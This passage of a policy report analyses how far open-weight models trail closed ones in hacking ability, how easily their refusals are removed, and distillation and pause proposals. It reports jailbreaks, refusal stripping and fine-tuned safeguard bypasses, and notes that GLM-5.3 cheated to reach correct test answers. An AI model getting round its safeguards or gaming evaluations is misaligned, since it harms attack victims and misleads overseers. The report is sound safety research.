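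The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs would add little if they all stalled at the same step.

### Other measurements

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind on that index. They trail by 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points, so by this measure it has not narrowed.

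Epoch also has an index for cyber skills alone. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that the best open model on it, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. This suggests that open models are further behind in hacking than in general. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in general. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released two months later.

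| Measurement | Open model | Closed models it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
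| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models since January 2026 | The frontier at the time | 4 months on average |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures are for cyber or general ability. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its results about other capabilities, so a four-month lag in hacking is weak evidence of how soon an open model will match the best closed ones at virology.

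The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give a lag in months, but K3 was clearly behind the leading US models. The main test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage it completes from a known flaw to a working attack, or exploit. K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76%. Those models also reached the last and most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it for none.

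On "The Last Ones", K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. This unreliability matters less when runs are cheap. If each run has a 10% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. However, the simulated network has no defenders, and a real company's security staff might notice one of the failed attempts.

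The security company Irregular tested K3 separately and came to a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a meaningful improvement over GLM-5.2, but K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of problems.

### Why the measures disagree

The choice of tasks can change the ranking completely. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, matched or beat all five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI. On that test the lag would be zero or less. But each application had 14 flaws, so the difference between DeepSeek's 93% and GLM-5.3's 86% is a single flaw per run. When most models find nearly every flaw, their scores barely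 distinguish them. ExploitBench, by contrast, has a last stage so hard that only a few models reach it.

Results also depend on how hard the evaluator works to draw out a model's ability. A model does better with well-chosen tools and instructions, a larger budget and a program that manages its work. UK AISI found that in late 2024 such additions raised the average success rate on one software benchmark by almost 40%. The institute made no special effort of this kind for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with one target and several months may well get more out of an open model than an evaluator with many models to test.

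The Decoder suggests that K3's uneven profile comes from the alleged distillation of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Fable's outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little hacking. This is conjecture, and it doesn't easily apply to GLM-5.2, which was closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability by CAISI's measure. If the conjecture is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread of dangerous skills as well as stopping individual users.

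Progress at the frontier also comes in jumps, which a lag in months doesn't show. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, 52 in April and 80 in May, and an open model comes out in August. If the open model scores 51, it has matched only the January model, so its lag is seven months. One more point would cut the lag to four months, but another 27 points, for a score of 79, would leave it at four.

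Something similar probably happened to K3. It beat GLM-5.2, which had matched the best closed models of February 2026, so subtracting dates would give K3 a lag of less than six months. That figure probably understates the gap in cyber ability, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had appeared in April with some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had ever seen.

The institutes tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions would have refused much of the work. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards might find an open model more useful than a stronger closed one on the day the open model comes out.

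### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level challenges and was the first model to complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI later counted four publicly released closed models that could complete all 32 steps. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

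A lag of four to seven months implies that an open equivalent should have appeared between 7 August and 7 November. UK AISI did not make this forecast, and it cautioned that one could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the April jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It released the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview.

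Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3 is close to being an equivalent of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes the main comparison, which used ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed on all of them.

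Anthropic sells closed models and had predicted that these skills would spread, so it has some interest in finding that they have. The evidence from other evaluators is mixed. CAISI, which Fasano and colleagues quote, also rated GLM-5.3 the best open model for cyber work. But Barry's estimate of six to seven months, if he counts from the model's release in August, goes back to January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but still behind the leading models. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model got some answers right by cheating, which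 makes its scores harder to interpret.

Tests on real software avoid some of these problems. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch in which GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of compute, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. A Russian report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that the attack took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop and worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla fixed the vulnerability on 27 October, after a warning from Epoch. Epoch also spent about $100,000 on a similar attempt against Chrome, which failed.

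The forecast seems to have come true for building exploits, judging mainly by Anthropic's comparison. The evidence is weaker for attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.3's results with Irregular look less impressive.

If an open model did match Mythos Preview in August, the autumn should have brought some of the damage people had feared from such a release. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that little had changed more than a month after the weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for what he now expects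 to be an expensive and turbulent period.

The disclosures are ambiguous evidence. Often a defender has found the disclosed flaw and is repairing it, and it is hard to tell whether the finder used an open model, a closed one or none. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, would harm only people who visited a web page prepared by the attacker.

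In December 2026 UK AISI reported on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has modern protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027.

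### What happens to refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and keep most of its abilities. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that had earlier piloted its benchmark, showed the effect on a larger scale in October 2026. It gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and scored each model out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on the most serious subjects. Three in five models failed, either by scoring below 90 or by giving at least one complete, specific answer about causing mass casualties.

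Unmodified open models scored about as well as closed ones, but CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that every model stripped of its refusals failed the test. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta published in 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 without its refusals. Stripped versions of popular models usually appear online less than three days after release, and the group found one build advertised as a stripped Alibaba model within a day. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

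The wait for an equivalent without safeguards is therefore the lag plus at most a few days. Open models' safeguards are often weak even before anyone removes them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally.

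Tech Against Terrorism's scores measure whether a model gives users what they ask for, not whether the answer is correct or whether anyone could carry it out. Uplift trials address that harder question. Llama 3.1 8B contains much less knowledge than a frontier model, so the drop in its score from 97 to 3 shows how fragile refusals are but is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is without them. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists or extremists had used the models it tested.

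Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects that a model stripped of its safeguards is not necessarily harmful, since refusals also block legitimate work. He gives the example of closed models that refused to help his company investigate a break-in at the company. CBS News quotes him as welcoming the benchmark as one signal among many, but he considers some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research.

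Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But the developer of a closed model can repair it, and these repairs seem to strengthen safeguards over time. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. The developer of an open model can improve the next version, but people who want the old one can keep it.

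### Safeguards that might last

Since refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous knowledge. The simplest approach is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used keywords and then a classifier to find texts related to biological weapons, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models without them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

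Resistance to 300 million tokens would probably stop a lone attacker, who would have to collect the texts and understand which ones mattered. A state with its own biologists could assemble more and better material, but it also needs a model's knowledge less. A more general weakness is that O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. The filtered model can still reason about those facts because of the rest of its training, so filtering works best against people who don't know what to look for.

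Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Knowledge about particular viruses is found in a fairly small number of texts, whereas hacking draws on ordinary programming. This is presumably why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill when Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training. *Deep Ignorance* also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

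Modular training is an attempt to get the benefits of filtering without giving up the knowledge altogether. The developer trains the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the network, then deletes that part before publishing the weights. In principle the developer could keep the complete version for vetted researchers. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested one such method on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as restoring knowledge that a standard method had removed from a finished model. The method also worked better than filtering when some texts were mislabelled, because unlabelled biology tended to collect in the same part of the network.

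AE Studio, a Californian software company that also does safety research, has worked on modular training with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls such methods possibly promising for open-weight models in a July 2026 statement published by the company, but he gives no results. Even if the separation were perfect, the published model could still use material that the user supplies. It would also be hard to decide where to separate hacking from programming, for the same reason that filtering works poorly there.

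Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that outsiders would remove the safeguards and tested how dangerous the result would be. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber tasks, with web browsing for the biological ones. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than what was already available, and published it.

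This kind of test protects nobody by itself, but it gives a developer a realistic estimate before an irreversible decision. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's version because the company judged its own model, without outside oversight, against a baseline that shifts as new models are released. If each new release is 5% more dangerous than the last, each might pass as not substantially worse, but after ten releases the danger would have grown by 63%. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

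The estimate can also go out of date. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders soon made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss stripped of its safeguards. Outsiders can go on combining the same weights with better training methods, search tools and specialised biology programs, and can add their own laboratory data, which OpenAI could not have included in its test.

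## Counting who can do frontier development from released weights

People who download a model and improve it start from months of computing that somebody else paid for. How close this brings them to frontier development depends on how much work remains. They may also get closer by copying a stronger model's answers, following published methods, or using a capable model to do part of the research.

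### What the download saves

A download replaces the initial training, and outsiders can estimate how much compute that took. For every token of training data, the chips do about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total number of operations, C, is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Most large open models are now "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

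Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, makes a good example because Moonshot trained it in two stages. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters, out of 1 trillion, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Moonshot then trained that base model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If the number of active parameters stayed the same, the two stages took

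6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

or 5.9 × 10²⁴ in all.

DeepSeek's reported figures help to convert this into dollars. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and so does V3, R1's base model. V3's initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens works out at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported that this took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. At the same speed and price, K2.5 would need 4.7 million chip-hours, or roughly 100 days on 2,000 chips, and would cost about $9.5 million. Moonshot must have spent more, because this estimate leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, post-training and salaries.

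### Whether post-training is still cheap

DeepSeek made R1 from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of this step at $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million for V3 as a whole. V3's weights were already public, so another group that knew the method could in principle have made something like R1 for a similar amount. The $294,000 doesn't include the research that led to the method, which probably cost more.

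Post-training has since come to use much more compute. In July 2025, xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2 had used more than 10% as much compute as the initial training. In March 2026, an employee of Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, said that the company had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and that only about a quarter of the total compute used to train Composer 2 had gone into the base model.

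If the base model costs B and the later training costs P, a developer who downloads the base model saves B/(B + P) of the total. That share was 95% for R1, at most 91% for V3.2 and a quarter for Composer 2. It would have been half for a model like Grok 4. By the estimate above, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 would have taken about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations and cost at least $28 million.

Composer 2 is also the closest thing to a test of whether outsiders can reach the frontier from released weights. In Cursor's own tests, the model came close to the leading closed models, but only at programming. Cursor was already a rich company, and the work of its millions of users gave it realistic tasks for training. The case shows that released weights can bring a well-funded specialist close to the frontier in its own field, but not that they let just anyone reach it.

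The higher cost of post-training weakens the argument that open weights create frontier developers, though by less than these percentages suggest. Developers usually publish a model after post-training, so anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the benefit of that work and has to pay only for the next improvement. Thousands of organisations could afford that improvement when it cost $294,000, but few can afford one that takes tens of millions of dollars and a large cluster of chips.

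### How fast the cost falls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, and chip prices stay the same, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and under $4 million after three. Chips also do more operations per dollar each year, so the actual cost should fall somewhat faster.

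Estimates of the rate vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The confidence interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After two years, the $100 million run would cost $3.6 million at the fast end and $31 million at the slow end. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, which came out a year earlier.

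Small developers may not get the full benefit of methods that save compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues which found that several of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs. A method that saves a frontier laboratory 90% of its compute might therefore save a university much less.

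Cheaper training also helps the leaders. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where everyone gets a better model for the same money. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each model and a follower spends $10 million. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year, the follower can afford the leader's present model after about 2.1 years. By then the leader's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $1 billion at the start, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of ten. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the developers with the most compute will probably discover new capabilities first.

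The access effect is therefore mostly a misuse problem. It would create new frontier developers only if the leaders stopped spending or ran out of ways to improve their models.

### Distillation and the allegations against Chinese laboratories

The simplest way to distil a stronger model is to collect many of its answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and train a weaker model to reproduce them. The stronger model can instead grade the weaker one's attempts, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

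DeepSeek demonstrated the first method openly in January 2025. It used about 800,000 examples, most written by R1, to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek was entitled to use R1 this way, and frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions.

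The dispute is over distillation without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using Claude to train rival models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September report's figures for individual companies.

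| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, but not of a stated number |

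Anthropic alleged that Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, to make Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also alleged that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and kept the exchanges for training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The September report also named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors.

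The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the three had responded publicly. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reported that Moonshot likewise had not responded to the White House's accusation over Fable.

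According to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, China's commerce ministry said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry, which is true but doesn't answer the charge of fraud. Anthropic later accused SenseTime, his former employer.

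Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check those records. Others have made similar claims. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models. The FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Together, these claims make it likely that large-scale distillation took place.

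It is much less clear how far the exchanges improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, so they probably contributed little. Alibaba's 151 million could matter far more. But Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence that K3 came from distillation, and that some credited its technical innovations. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, but only the accused companies could run it.

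Z.ai's experience suggests some of the limits of distillation. Anthropic reported that the company first tried to extract Fable's cyber skills, couldn't get past its defences, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Yet in Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed attacks on which Opus 4.6 had failed every time, so copying Opus 4.6 cannot by itself explain the result. Z.ai also allegedly took reasoning from the newer Opus 4.8, but its own training may explain much of the improvement. Developers can also keep a model out of reach by not selling it to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were available only to selected customers.

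In his July statement on open weights, published by Anthropic, Amodei estimated that distillation could bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. This fits the measured lags reasonably well. A laboratory that only copies stays behind because it has to wait for a model to copy. If it also does good research of its own, it might surpass the model it copied at some tasks.

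Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that distillers still need a minimum amount of compute. The simplest method doesn't seem to need much. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of what Moonshot used in the second stage of K2.5. Training a model of K2.5's size on those tokens would take about 47,000 chip-hours and cost under $100,000 at the earlier price. Using Claude as a grader would need more compute, because the weaker model has to make many attempts at each problem. For most newcomers, a bigger obstacle than compute is getting a strong model to train, which released weights provide.

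### Published methods and automated research

Developers also publish how they trained their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is not a Moonshot project despite its name, describes six models whose makers released the weights, training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. In its makers' own tests against four open-weight models of about the same date, including GLM-5.2, it ranked first or second on most benchmarks of programming and multi-step tasks. A new team could study and repeat every stage of the training and avoid many expensive mistakes, but it would still have to pay for the compute.

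Some new methods take little compute to discover. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations, to work out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s running at the speed DeepSeek achieved would perform that many operations in about four days. Training K2.5 took almost 6,000 times as many. A university group could afford such an experiment and publish the result. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and only developers with big clusters can find out which.

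Capable models can take over some of this research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Most such evidence concerns closed models. However, according to Infobae's account of the September report, Alibaba used Claude to build training infrastructure and study new model designs, so a closed model can help a rival with its research as well as its training data.

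An open model with the same skills would give every laboratory this help, and nobody could cut it off. The open models of late 2026 are only a few months behind the closed ones in general ability, so they can presumably do some of this work already. It is less clear how much difference this help makes. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026, although the leading laboratories were already using their models heavily. An automated researcher also needs chips to test its ideas, so it would help a laboratory with 100,000 chips more than a laboratory with 100.

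### Chips, power, data and staff

A model of Kimi K3's size is hard even to run. According to SemiAnalysis, which tests AI hardware, K3 has 896 expert networks and uses only 16 of them at a time, plus two that are always active. This greatly reduces the computing per token, but all 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 terabytes, must still be held in memory. An Nvidia GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need five chips, and a practical system needs about eight. If each chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost about $350,000 a year.

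Changing the model takes more chips. Updating all the weights the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3, which requires at least 156 of the same chips. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. They can teach a model a company's house style or remove its refusals, but they would probably not be enough to advance the frontier.

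Chips are the main limit on frontier training. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese laboratories partly make up for this with smuggled chips and data centres in Southeast Asia. Their own executives also complain of a shortage. Meinhardt and colleagues found that it affects smaller developers most. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai each concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has the resources to develop a whole family of them. Moonshot still built K3 under these conditions, so a capable laboratory with limited access to chips may stay behind the leaders, but not far behind.

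Power is a smaller obstacle for followers. The 2,000 chips in the K2.5 example would draw about three megawatts with cooling, as much as a medium-sized factory. The largest frontier data centres need hundreds of megawatts, and few places can supply that much power quickly.

Ordinary training text is no longer scarce, since projects such as K2-Horizon give theirs away. Good tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to get because each needs a reliable way to check the answer, and this difficulty is one reason for distillation. Anthropic reported in February that distillers sometimes used Claude to generate tens of thousands of such tasks.

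Skilled people may be the hardest resource to buy. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing the frontier, and most of them work for a few companies in a few cities. A state can train its own specialists or recruit them abroad, but that takes years.

### What four kinds of actor could do

The table separates four abilities. Running a model means operating a copy of a large open model such as Kimi K3, and adapting it means changing its behaviour by post-training. Matching the frontier means building a model about as good as the best closed ones, and advancing it means building a better one. The table assumes that the hostile state isn't a major power. The answers are estimates for late 2026, and the least certain is whether a hostile state could match the frontier, because such states vary so much. Iran has many good engineers and few advanced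 chips, while a richer state might hire the engineers and buy the chips.

| | Run | Adapt | Match the frontier | Advance the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | Yes, if it can rent chips without attracting attention; smaller models are easier | Removing refusals, or downloading a version without them | No | No |
| Small company | Yes, on rented chips | Yes, for its own products | Only in a narrow field, and with tens of millions of dollars | Unlikely, except at a specialised task |
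| Hostile state | Yes, on bought or smuggled chips | Yes, including for military and cyber work | Probably not, though it could follow some months or years behind | Very unlikely without a large supply of chips and staff |
| Major power | Yes | Yes | Yes for the United States; China is a few months behind overall and level on some tests | Yes for the United States; possible for China, mainly depending on chips |

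## Working out what released weights do to a coordinated pause

If only the United States and China can advance the frontier, a coordinated pause might need few parties. Published weights could still weaken it by helping others catch up, or by leaving so much capability available that stopping achieves little. How serious this is depends partly on the terms of the pause, which differ a good deal across the 2026 proposals.

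### What the 2026 proposals ask for

Researchers discussed joint pauses well before 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers would pause when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) put their number at 1,324 a few days later. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (text reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being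 Able to Pace the*). Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the statement and hoped to develop the tools alongside other laboratories and "the open-source community" (thezvi).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather that all of them slowed down than that none did, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so without an agreement they all continue. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies on 4 September to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

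A week later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each frontier company would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by AI's growing role in building its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

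Amodei was proposing a slowdown, not a halt. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined principles for a law instead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that the law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

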